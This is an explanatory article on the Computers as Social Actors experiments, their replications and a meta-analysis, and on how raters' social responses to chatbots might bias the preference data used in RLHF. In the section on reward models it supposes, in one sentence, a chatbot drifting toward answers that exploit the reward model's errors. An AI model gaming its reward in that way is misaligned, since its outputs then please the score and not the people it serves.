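# Do people treat chatbots as social actors, and how does that bias preference data?

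## What did the original experiments claim, and how do human judgments train a chatbot?

Computers as Social Actors (CASA) is the name of both a research programme in communication and psychology and its central claim, that people apply human social rules to computers while knowing that they are machines. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, two professors of communication at Stanford University, developed it in the 1990s with desktop computers that showed fixed text or played speech. The claim now has practical relevance because companies train chatbots partly on human judgments of their answers, and the people making those judgments are dealing with a machine that replies to them. Evidence about whether people treat chatbots socially does not settle how that behaviour affects training.

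CASA belongs to a broader claim, the media equation. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, drew on thirty-five studies to argue that people respond to media as they respond to real people and places. "Media" here includes television and pictures as well as computers, and some of the studies measured reactions unrelated to manners, such as how viewers react to objects that seem to move towards them. CASA is narrower. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, limit it to machines that give off enough social cues and that a user can take for the source of a message rather than a channel for someone else's. The distinction matters because a jump in attention at a looming picture is poor evidence that people would be polite to a computer.

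### How the experiments worked

Reeves and Nass describe their method, in a deliberately somewhat oversimplified form, as seven steps. The researcher goes to the social science section of a library, picks a finding about how people respond to each other, and looks for the sentence that sums up the rule, such as "people like those who praise them, even when they have not earned it". The researcher then replaces the word for one of the people with "computer", which gives the prediction that people will like a computer that praises them. The researcher makes the same change to the original test, so if a human tutor praised students, a computer tutor now does. The researcher runs the experiment, analyses the data by the standards of the original, and checks whether the old result appears again. The last step is to draw lessons for designers and for theory.

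Within each experiment, all participants went through the same session on the same kind of machine, except for one social detail that differed between groups. In the politeness studies, everyone read the same facts, took the same test and answered the same questions, and the groups differed only in who or what asked the questions. Reeves and Nass also chose participants who should have been hard to fool. Everyone in the politeness studies used computers daily, and many wrote their own programs, so a belief that computers have feelings was unlikely to explain their behavior.

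Six effects from 1994 to 2000 recur in the later literature. People rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a second computer or a paper questionnaire did. They gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one. Nass and Moon's 2000 review article grouped this habit with politeness as "overlearned" social behaviour. People also preferred computers that flattered them to those that did not. According to Griffin's textbook chapter on *The Media Equation*, students with dominant personalities liked a computer that phrased its advice assertively, while submissive students liked a tentative one. Listeners judged a female-voiced computer to be more expert on love and relationships and a male-voiced one to know more about computers. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), people who expected to receive the same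 evaluation as a computer thought its information better and moved their own answers closer to it.

In the politeness and team experiments, no participant dealt with a human partner. The experiments compared groups of computer users with each other, and the findings about how people treat other people came from earlier psychology. A successful substitution therefore shows that the social rule has some influence on how people behave towards machines. It cannot show that the influence is as strong as it would be with a person, although "media equal real life" sounds like a claim that it is.

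Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, made the missing comparison between computer and human partners. They had 130 undergraduates discuss by text which items to save after a plane crash in the desert. Some believed their partner was a computer program and others believed it was a student in the next room, but every reply came from the same script. Those who believed they had a human partner wrote longer comments, averaging 35 words against 28. They also made about four times as many remarks about the relationship, such as compliments, self-disclosure, deference or hostility (11.9 per conversation against 2.8). This fourfold gap contradicts the claim that people treat computers and humans equally, but it is consistent with the more modest CASA claim that people respond socially to computers, since those who thought they were typing to a program still made some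 such remarks.

Paul Dourish, then at Apple Research Laboratories, raised a different objection in a review of *The Media Equation*. He accepted the results but doubted that they supported the conclusion. He thought the social rules were so broad that they left out the context in which people follow them. He also thought a laboratory is a peculiar social setting, where participants may be responding more to the experimenter than to the computer. Reeves and Nass had a partial answer to the second point. None of their participants guessed that the politeness studies were about politeness, or that the number of computers mattered, so they would not have known which answers would please the experimenter.

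### Habit without belief

After the politeness experiments, the researchers explained their prediction to the participants. All the participants said confidently that they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would. Reeves and Nass believed they were sincere, and concluded that the polite response was automatic and that people could not detect it through introspection.

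The proposed mechanism starts when a machine shows a cue that people otherwise meet only in other people, such as using language, taking turns, or doing a job like tutoring. The cue triggers a social script, a learned sequence of behaviour for that kind of situation, which the person follows without asking whether a machine warrants it. The person still knows it is a machine, but that knowledge doesn't affect the response. CASA researchers call this response "mindless", which they don't mean as an insult. On this account, people can override the habit, but doing so takes effort, and they tend to fail when they are tired or distracted.

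Reeves and Nass attributed the habit of treating computers as social actors to evolution. They argued that for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain has no ready way to treat a talking object as anything else. Nass and Moon put more weight on social scripts that people have repeated with each other so often that they follow them automatically. The two explanations are compatible, but an evolved bias should persist however familiar computers become, whereas people can learn new scripts.

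Social responses of this sort differ from anthropomorphism as the CASA researchers came to define it. They did not make this distinction at first. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, the abstract of a Stanford talk, Nass (1992) wrote that people with computer experience "exhibit anthropomorphism", and the term also opens the title of a 1993 conference paper, *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*. By 1996 Reeves and Nass were using it for the mistaken belief that an object is human, which they considered rare. Nass and Moon reserved it for a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics", in a passage that Lombard and Xu (2021) quote in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*. Anthropomorphism in this sense cannot explain the results, because the participants held no such belief. Lombard and Xu prefer a looser definition and call the unreflective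 response "mindless anthropomorphism". To that extent the disagreement is about terminology, but whether a social response requires belief in a machine's mind is a factual question. The experiments with programmers and daily users are fairly good evidence that it does not.

CASA is much vaguer about when the habit takes over. Nass and Moon conceded that the theory does not pinpoint when or why mindless behaviour will occur, and "enough cues" has no agreed measure. Gambino and colleagues give a stapler with googly eyes as an example of something with too few cues, but such an obvious case does little to locate the threshold. This vagueness makes the theory hard to refute. When an expected effect fails to appear, a defender can always reply that the cues were too weak or that the participants had stopped to think, and Gambino and colleagues raise the second possibility for several of the failures.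 The threshold is probably not the main difficulty with chatbots. Lombard and Xu expect responsiveness alone to be sufficient, and a text chatbot is very responsive, even without a face or voice, because it replies to whatever the user has just typed.

### The computer or its programmer?

Reeves and Nass gave two replies to the objection that people who are polite to a computer are really being polite to its programmer, which would be ordinary politeness toward a person. When asked, no participant reported having thought about a programmer. Participants who had used two computers also assumed that the same programmer was behind both, yet they had been franker about the first computer when answering on the second. If they had been sparing the programmer's feelings, they should have been equally polite on both.

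The second reply is better. The first is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, which holds that people cannot report why they respond socially to machines. If their denials of being polite are unreliable, there is little reason to trust them when they say they weren't thinking of a programmer.

An experiment can get around this difficulty by changing what people believe about the source. Sundar and Nass (2000) did this in two studies, reported in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. In the first, everyone had an identical interaction with a computer, but the experimenters told one group that they were dealing with computers and another that they were interacting with the software's programmers. If people have the programmer in mind anyway, the two groups should respond alike, but they responded differently. The second study replaced the programmer with a hypothetical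 "networker", and the responses again differed from those of people who thought they were dealing with the computer.

Sundar and Nass took this as evidence that people treat the computer as an independent source. It does count against the idea that users ordinarily picture a programmer. What they picture instead is less certain, because an instruction to think of a programmer makes that person vivid, and people may treat a vivid person differently from one only faintly in mind. Dourish had argued before these studies that a reader who angrily throws away a newspaper is not reacting to it as a social actor, and that an open office door carries social meaning without being one. Things can matter socially because of the people behind them. Chatbot users have less reason to picture a programmer, since no programmer wrote the sentence on the screen, but they could still have the company in mind.

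### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers written by people. For any prompt, the resulting model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and engineers call this mapping from prompts to probabilities a policy. The next stage is preference-based fine-tuning, most often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy before this stage is the base policy.

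*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, illustrates the process with an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model by present standards, gives only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater (anyone whose judgment of an answer is recorded, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user) prefers GPT-4's answer.

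That choice is one item of preference data, which consists of the prompt, the two answers and a label marking the winner, without the rater's reason. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer, more careful and more courteous, and nobody can tell from the label alone which of these qualities led the rater to choose it.

Developers ask raters to choose between two answers because most people find this far easier than writing an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone or politeness that have no single correct form. But raters can judge only a tiny share of the answers a model might produce, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. They typically take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, which is the score for an answer to a given prompt.

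The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices. For two answers A and B to the same prompt:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, then d is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that raters will choose A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 in 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1.

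Predicted choices depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so scores of 7 and 6 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1. Comparisons therefore show only how far an answer's score is above or below that of another answer to the same prompt, never its absolute score, as Liu and colleagues point out.

In the last step the chatbot itself changes. It generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is only an approximation of what raters want, and a chatbot that pursued its score without restraint could drift into answers that exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the base policy. The quantity they maximise is

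average score − τ × (distance from the base policy)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The developers choose τ, and a larger value keeps the chatbot closer to its earlier behaviour by reducing the reward model's influence.

A variant called direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparisons but trains the chatbot on them without a separate reward model. Developers also use feedback from other AI systems, and rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Human choices are one of several influences on a finished chatbot. They most directly affect qualities that cannot be checked automatically, many of them social, such as tone, warmth, tact and how readily the chatbot agrees.

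Reeves and Nass addressed a similar problem in their 1996 advice on product testing. They wrote that the computer that presents a product should not also ask for the evaluation, because people will answer more favourably than they feel. Where a human interviewer helps someone use a product, they recommended showing two products and asking about the differences, since a person who is comparing products is not thinking about how to be polite. Pairwise preference data already has that form. The Bradley–Terry formula also reduces the concern somewhat, because a rater who is equally kind to both answers does not change the difference between their scores. But one answer may praise the rater's question or take the rater's side while the other does neither. If raters respond socially to the machine they are judging, how much do their labels reflect that response, and how much do they reflect the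 quality of the answer?

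## Are people still polite to a machine that asks how well it did?

Politeness is the CASA finding closest to what chatbot raters do, because participants in those experiments also rated a computer. Reeves and Nass illustrated the idea with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people "How am I doing?" Most people would tell him he was doing fine, then give a less flattering answer to a pollster who called that evening. If people treat computers the same way, a computer's ratings should be higher when the computer itself asks for them. They should also be more uniform, because polite answers vary less than honest ones.

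### The original experiment

Nass, Moon and Carney published the full account of the experiment in 1999 as *Are People Polite to Computers?*, five years after a first report. Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part, in three groups of ten. To repeat the experiment, Heyselaar (2023) set out the procedure step by step in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

The session began with tutoring. The computer showed each student twenty facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and after each one the student rated on a three-point scale how much they already knew about it. To make the session feel like an exchange rather than just reading, the experimenter had told students that the computer would choose the facts from a set of a thousand to suit their knowledge. In fact, everyone saw the same twenty in the same order. The students then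 took a test of twelve multiple-choice questions, which the computer had supposedly drawn from a set of five thousand. They believed that each question had a correct answer, but none did.

Next the computer marked the test. It told every student that they had got the same eight questions right, and as it went through the questions it praised its own teaching with comments such as "this computer performed extremely well". The self-praise made it clear that a favourable evaluation would be the polite one. The researchers otherwise kept the machine as impersonal as they could. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" and never "I", and used no language that suggested emotions.

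Finally, the students rated how well adjectives such as "helpful", "competent", "fair" and "warm" described the tutoring and the scoring. The researchers combined the 21 ratings into one score. One group answered on the computer that had just taught them, another on an identical computer elsewhere, and the third on paper.

The average score was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. The individual ratings also varied less on the same computer, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 against 2.5, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Ratings on paper were also lower and more varied than those on the same computer. Reeves and Nass report the same pattern in a version with recorded speech, and no more politeness towards a talking computer than towards one that showed text.

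The gap between the two computers is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology, but each group had only ten people. With groups that small, a difference must reach roughly 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a modest effect will be either missed or overestimated. If the true politeness bonus were a third of a standard deviation, the result would have been significant only if the measured difference were almost three times that size.

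### The same test in 2022

Heyselaar ran the first direct replication, repeating the original procedure at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The 132 participants went through the same tutoring, test and self-praise from the computer. Then 74 of them evaluated the computer on the machine they had used, and 58 on an identical one in the next room. Both groups gave it an average rating of 5.7, and the spread of the ratings did not differ reliably either (2.2 on the same computer, 2.1 on the other).

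These numbers are good evidence against an effect anywhere near the original size. They imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 standard deviations in the polite direction to about 0.4 in the opposite direction. That range includes a small politeness bonus of 0.2, which a study this size would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting. Heyselaar had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect of 0.5, which was reasonable given the original result.

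Heyselaar cautions that she could not obtain the original model of computer. A more serious problem is that people are now used to devices that share data through the cloud, so participants may have assumed that the first computer had access to what they typed into the second, and may have been polite on both. The averages are compatible with this, since the different-computer group in 2022 scored the tutor at 5.7, close to the 5.6 from the polite group in the 1990s and well above the 4.5 from the frank group. But a comparison across three decades, two countries and two student populations is weak evidence. For example, the Dutch students may simply have enjoyed the facts about American teenagers more.

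Heyselaar left out the paper questionnaire, which would have been the most obvious check on the cloud explanation because nobody imagines that a sheet of paper reports back to the computer. Leaving it out did make the comparison between computers cleaner, since people might answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness, as the original study had acknowledged.

The 2022 null result can't show whether the effect wore off as computers lost their novelty, as Heyselaar believes, or whether the original estimate was far too high from the start, because nobody had repeated the procedure in the intervening years. Her title is also broader than her evidence, which covers only one of many social responses. She acknowledges this and calls for direct replications of the others.

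### Phones, websites and robots

Conceptual replications test the same idea with different machines or procedures. The earliest on handheld devices went against the prediction. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002) had 25 people carry out seven tasks on a smartphone or one of four personal digital assistants (early pocket computers). People voiced fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present than when it was absent. Their success on the tasks seemed to explain their attitudes much better than the device's presence did. None of them had used such a device before, which counts against the view that novelty makes people polite.

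A smartphone experiment at the University of Würzburg is weaker evidence of politeness than its place on Heyselaar's list of successful replications suggests. The 108 participants learned facts about Canada from a phone, then rated its tutoring on that phone, on a second phone of the same model, or on their own phone. Ratings on the tutoring phone and the second phone, the comparison that matches the original study, were practically the same. Ratings were lower only when people answered on their own phones. The researchers interpreted this as politeness, reasoning that people side with their own phone. But these participants could equally have been comparing the tutoring phone with the one they were used to, and judging it more strictly as a result.

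People may be polite to a website rather than to the computer they use to view it. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) varied both the computer and the website on which 72 people gave their evaluations. Changing the website shifted the evaluations by about half a standard deviation, with a confidence interval from almost zero to almost one, while changing the computer made no reliable difference. If this result is right, users may now treat the software as the social actor, so switching hardware, which was the whole manipulation in the original experiment, means little to them. That would be another explanation for a null result with two desktop computers, and people might still be polite to a chatbot, which they recognise as the same chatbot on any device.

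If more human-like cues make people more polite, robots should produce the strongest effect. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had 107 students at a military university in Munich chat for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot that an operator secretly controlled. Then either Pepper, a different kind of humanoid robot or a tablet asked the students to evaluate the chat and Pepper. On a five-point scale, Pepper's likability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. Students who answered on the tablet also rated the quality of the conversation highest. None of these differences was statistically significant.

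Leichtmann and Nitsch interpreted this result cautiously. They would have needed about 222 participants, twice as many as they had, for a good chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. The students had also enjoyed the conversation, so they had no need to tell a white lie. Participants averaged 3.3 out of 5 when asked how much they had thought about "the human behind the machine" during the evaluation, whereas Reeves and Nass's participants had denied thinking of a programmer at all. Any politeness people show to a robot may therefore be partly meant for its makers.

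FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication of the 1999 paper *Are People Polite to Computers?*. It marks that replication, Leichtmann and Nitsch's, as failed and omits Heyselaar's, which was far closer to the original. Together, the later experiments make a large, general politeness bonus very unlikely. A small bonus that appears only with some machines remains possible, and most of these studies were too small to detect it.

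### Saying please is a different matter

Saying "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot is a different kind of politeness from giving it an inflated evaluation. An inflated evaluation misstates what the person thinks, but courteous wording need not, since a user can write "Thanks, but this is completely wrong" and mean it. Evidence about one is therefore poor evidence about the other, and an older experiment shows that the two can diverge.

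Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave forty students a mock job interview over loudspeakers. Every student heard the same recorded voice, distorted so that it could pass for either a person on a poor connection or a speech program. The researchers told half the students that the interviewer was a human and half that it was a computer, and filmed them with a hidden camera. Students who believed they were talking to a person smiled more and filled their silences more often, but they rated the interviewer no differently afterwards. The interviewer's verdict had more effect on the ratings. Students who "got the job" found the interviewer more likable and more expert, whether they thought it was a human or a computer.

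So the students showed more courtesy towards a supposed human without giving the human better marks. But the researchers note that the study had little power to detect differences in the ratings. The rating form also came from the experimenter rather than the interviewer, which removed the face-to-face pressure that the politeness experiments relied on.

The largest experiment on polite wording toward modern chatbots is *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025). In it, 1,684 participants completed a series of text-based tasks with a conversational AI system, shown with no icon, a robot icon or a human face. The researchers measured politeness from linguistic markers in what participants typed. Politeness declined as the conversation went on, rose briefly at the start of a second task and then fell again. Participants who saw a human-like face stayed polite for longer.

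Politeness also fell faster than it did in a benchmark dataset of conversations between people. This comparison is the weakest part of the study, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to a human partner. The benchmark came from different people in different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a faster decline fits Shechtman and Horowitz's finding that people who thought they had a human partner put far more into the relationship. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) adds that the experiment ran between May and July 2024 with a single model that the researchers did not name, so its results may not carry over to current chatbots.

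Habitual use does not seem to make people ruder. In Lazebnik and colleagues' raw figures, frequent AI users were less polite, but once the analysis adjusted for other differences between participants, daily users were slightly more polite. Younger participants were less polite overall, and younger people may also use AI more, which would explain the reversal. Speaking may also make people more polite than typing does. *No Universal Courtesy* describes an experiment in which 25 people used more polite wording when they spoke to ChatGPT than when they typed, but that sample is far too small to rely on, and voice had made no difference to ratings in the 1990s.

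Outside the laboratory, people are rarely polite to chatbots. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. An automated classifier labelled the user's tone as blunt in 81.5 per cent of them, neutral in 11.6, polite in 5.6, rude in 0.9 and deferential in 0.4. The exact shares depend on where the classifier draws the line between blunt and neutral, and the researchers had refined each category scheme against only ten hand-checked conversations. No comparable figure exists for how people write to a human assistant they could message at any hour. Still, blunt conversations outnumbered polite ones by more than fourteen to one, so courtesy was clearly not the norm.

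Users who are curt with a chatbot are not necessarily frank when they rate it. Someone who types commands without a "please" might still hesitate to mark down an answer, just as a customer who orders curtly may tell the waiter that everything was fine.

### Are people franker with an AI interviewer?

People shade their answers to an interviewer mainly to spare the interviewer's feelings or to protect their own image, for example by playing down debts or drinking. Sociologists call the public image at stake in both cases "face". The politeness experiments are about the interviewer's face, while most research on AI interviewers is about the respondent's.

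Researchers knew long before chatbots that people disclose more about sensitive matters to a computer than to a person. Reeves and Nass themselves mention this as a reason their prediction might look silly. The finding is in tension with the media equation, because someone who treated a computer just like a person should be as embarrassed in front of it. But the two can both be true if people treat computers only partly as social actors, so that they are polite to a machine without feeling that it could think less of them.

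Recent work mostly suggests that AI interviewers are suited to sensitive questions, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusions imply. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for topics such as money and sexuality, where a human interviewer may draw socially desirable answers. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports two waves of trial calls with questions on personal finances, crime and violence. Most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI as with a human, but that includes everyone who saw no difference. Only six people in the second wave, and none in the first, said they were more comfortable with the AI. Comfort was also self-reported, and people can be comfortable while giving misleading answers.

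Longer answers are not necessarily more candid. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to different combinations of fixed questions and AI interviews about immigration and tariffs. People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, in the AI interviews, and were no less satisfied. Those who answered a fixed question before the interview gave more extreme answers when asked it again. They may have become less cautious, or arguing for a view may have strengthened it. The experiment had no human interviewers, so it could not test whether the machine made people more candid.

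Even if people are less guarded with a machine, their answers may not be true. Causal Map (2026), a company that develops AI interviewing, warns that respondents may instead say what they think the algorithm rewards. It cites hiring research by Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) in which answers could show less social desirability bias but also predict less. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) advises researchers not to rely on AI interviews alone for sensitive topics. Among its 66 participants, 27 per cent complained of limited depth and 23 per cent missed human interaction.

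Two findings bear more directly on whether people spare the machine itself. The first is from *InterviewPlayground* (2026), which compared human participants in AI-led interviews with simulated ones. In the interviews that people found least comfortable, they often didn't tell the interviewer and complained only in a survey afterwards, whereas simulated participants were more likely to object during the interview. This looks like politeness to the interviewer, but the researchers read only a handful of the worst-rated transcripts for each interviewer, and they did not vary who asked. A survey that invites complaints will also collect more of them than an interview about something else, even if politeness plays no part.

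The second is from *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), an experiment in which chatbots questioned 1,800 survey respondents and sorted their free-text answers into categories during the conversation. The chatbots made slightly too many false matches, which the researchers traced to acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to say yes. Some people accepted a wrong classification of their own words. Acquiescence also occurs in paper questionnaires, where there is nobody to please, so it need not be a social response to the chatbot. Either way, anyone who collects ratings faces a similar problem, because respondents agree with the machine's account of its own work more than they should.

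### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have run a modern version of the 1990s experiment, which would resemble in-chat feedback more closely than the existing studies do. Everyone would have the same conversation with a chatbot built on a language model. The chatbot would then ask some of them, in the chat, how well it had done, and the rest would answer the same question on a separate, visibly independent form.

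The older results do not fill the gap very well. Heyselaar's desktop computer showed a fixed script, and Leichtmann and Nitsch's robot made small talk for ninety seconds. A current chatbot may have spent an hour helping someone with a tax return or a break-up, and it answers in the first person, which the original researchers deliberately avoided. These differences could make people more polite. But a thumbs-up button under an answer is a much weaker request for an opinion than a question from a computer that has just praised its own teaching. Many users may assume that the request comes from the company, or from nobody in particular.

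The new experiment would need a session with some visible mistakes, because satisfied users have no criticism to soften. It would also need nearly 400 people in each group, forty times as many as Nass, Moon and Carney had, to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations. Participants should judge pairs of answers as well as whole sessions, with one answer in each pair more agreeable than the other, because a bonus given equally to both answers cancels out in a comparison.

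## Do people return favours, share and confide with a machine as they would with a person?

A person loses nothing by politely inflating a rating. Returning a favour takes effort, sharing takes money, and confiding risks embarrassment, so these behaviours are a stronger test of the CASA claim than politeness is. Researchers have also often studied them with both human and machine partners.

### The original claims

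Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, randomly assigned 76 people to four groups for two seemingly unrelated tasks. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed. Half the participants got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In the second, a computer asked for help with a colour palette meant to match human perception, and participants could compare as many colours as they liked. Half did this on the computer that had run the search, and half on an identical machine.

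People who had received useful results made 11.0 comparisons on average for the computer that had helped them, against 5.9 for a different one. They also worked for longer, 104 seconds against 60. Both groups took about ten seconds per comparison, so the extra comparisons and the extra time are a single effect. Fogg and Nass also report more correct answers (4.47 against 3.19) as evidence of better work. But people who make more comparisons have more chances to get one right, and Fogg and Nass do not say how many answers they marked. They also found signs of retaliation, since people who had received mediocre results from a computer made more mistakes when working for it than for a different one.

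The reported sizes of these effects are hard to trust. For the number of comparisons, the paper gives a t value (the difference between two averages divided by its standard error) of 14.60, with 19 people in each group. That would put the groups' averages almost five standard deviations apart, with hardly any overlap between the groups. The paper also marks a t value of 6.83 as significant only at the 0.01 level, when the true level would be far below 0.001. The numbers would make more sense if some were F values, which are the squares of t values when two groups are compared. The difference in comparisons would then be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is still very large.

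The favour in Fogg and Nass's experiment was a small data-labelling task. If people label more, or more carefully, for a machine that has just served them well, this matters to anyone who collects judgments from a chatbot's users. But the experiment asked participants about colours, not about the quality of the computer's own answers.

Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, tried to reproduce the finding that people give more help to a computer that has helped them. Psychology students at the University of Utah ranked items for survival in a desert with advice from a computer. In one condition, the computer appeared to search its whole database for 22 seconds, offered relevant facts and gave the student a final score of 47 out of 50. In the other, it searched for two seconds, offered irrelevant facts and gave a score of 13. In both conditions,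 the computer then asked the student to help it rank colours by brightness for as long as they liked. Students gave the helpful computer no more help than the unhelpful one.

This was a conceptual replication, because it compared a helpful computer with an unhelpful one, whereas the 1997 study compared the same computer with a different one. If anything, the change should have widened the gap, since gratitude would raise the number of favours in one group while retaliation lowered it in the other. But the analysis covered only 54 students, so it could reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. Gerritsen and colleagues had also excluded seven students who did an exceptionally large number of favours and who may have been the most grateful. The reciprocity effect looks weaker than it did in 1997, though this study could have missed a moderate one.

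*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that people were more likely to reveal intimate information to a computer that had first revealed something about itself, and that the sequence of the exchange also mattered. A second experiment gave evidence that such exchanges influenced how people later behaved as consumers.

### Two claims that need different control groups

Like the politeness experiments, Fogg and Nass's had no human partners, so it shows a social response to computers but not that the response is as strong as it would be to a person. The strength of the effect they measured is

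comparisons for the computer that helped − comparisons for a different computer = 11.0 − 5.9 = 5.1

Testing whether the effect is equally strong with human partners would require two more groups, one working for a person who had helped them and one for a person who had not. If people treat computers and humans alike, the difference between these two groups should also be about 5.1.

Most later experiments only compare how much people give to, trust or confide in a machine versus a person. This comparison can understate or overstate how much people reciprocate with machines. People might give a machine less overall, yet increase their help after it has helped them just as much as they would for a person. They might also confide equally in both, yet return a disclosure only when it comes from a person.

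Shechtman and Horowitz came close to the full design by varying both how assertive the scripted partner was and whether people thought it was human. Participants who believed they had a human partner answered assertive remarks with more advice and commands of their own. Those who believed it was a program reacted much the same to assertive and deferential wording. Participants who had described themselves as assertive averaged nearly three hostile remarks towards a domineering "person", but stayed calm when the same lines came from a "program". Believing the partner was human therefore changed how people reacted to the partner's behaviour, as well as how much they said.

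### What 146 studies with human partners found

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, selected 162 studies from 11,456 records to compare people's responses to a machine with their responses to a person. The pooled analysis used 468 effect sizes from 146 of these studies. The machines included robots, virtual humans and chatbots. In every study, people went through the same one-to-one interaction with a machine and with a partner they took to be human. The two partners had to match in role and performance, and could differ only in voice and appearance. Otherwise, people might treat a machine worse simply because it was worse at the job.

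Zhou and colleagues expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A negative value means people showed less of the response with a machine than with a person. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Response | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency attributed to the partner | −0.705 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
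| Prosocial behaviour | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Responsibility attributed to the partner | −0.511 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Perceived competence | −0.457 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Moral engagement | −0.376 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.352 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Perceived social presence | −0.284 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Trust as people report it | −0.109 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
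| Strategic play in economic games | −0.086 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Trust as people act on it | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Social alignment | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Task performance | 0.008 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |
| People's sense of their own control | 0.010 | −0.14 to 0.16 | 9 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.025 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

Prosocial behaviour here includes how much people share in a dictator game, where one player alone decides how to split a sum of money, and how far they adapt to a partner's point of view in a joint task. A gap of 0.65 means that about three in four people with a human partner behaved more generously than the average person with a machine. Moral engagement covers moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt. Only nine studies measured prosocial behaviour and only eight measured moral engagement, but their results agreed well with each other.

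The findings on agency (the capacity to act intentionally) and responsibility depend much more on the setting. The gap in agency was 1.25 in face-to-face studies but only 0.37, and not statistically significant, when people dealt with their partner through a computer. The gap in responsibility was 0.63 in online studies that asked people to imagine an interaction. It was 0.19 and not significant in laboratory studies where people actually interacted, though there were only three of those. People use text chatbots through a screen and in real time, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide.

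Because a statistically non-significant difference does not show that two things are equal, Zhou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of a difference and of no difference. The data on self-disclosure were about 11 times as likely if people confide equally in machines and humans as if they don't. The ratio was about 13 for trust shown in behaviour, such as relying on a partner when the outcome is uncertain, and 19 for social alignment, which includes taking advice and moving in step with a partner. It was only 4 for strategic play. It was below 3 for self-reported trust, so people may report trusting machines slightly less.

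Zhou and colleagues also pooled results on nine measures of how people experienced the interaction, from satisfaction to workload, and found no significant difference on any of them. Some of these estimates are too imprecise to be informative. For example, the estimate for how natural the interaction felt was −0.37, with an interval from −1.24 to 0.50.

Together, the results suggest that people rely on a capable machine about as readily as on a capable person, but feel they owe it less. This fits the strong reading of "media equal real life" fairly well for trust and disclosure, but contradicts it for generosity and guilt.

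None of this evidence comes from chatbots built on current language models. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the few they found with generative AI because those did not meet their criteria. Most of the machines followed fixed rules, used older machine learning or had a hidden human operator, and most participants met their partner only once. The pooled figures also show only that people share less with machines than with people, not whether they share more with a machine that has been generous first.

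### Who returns a machine's trust?

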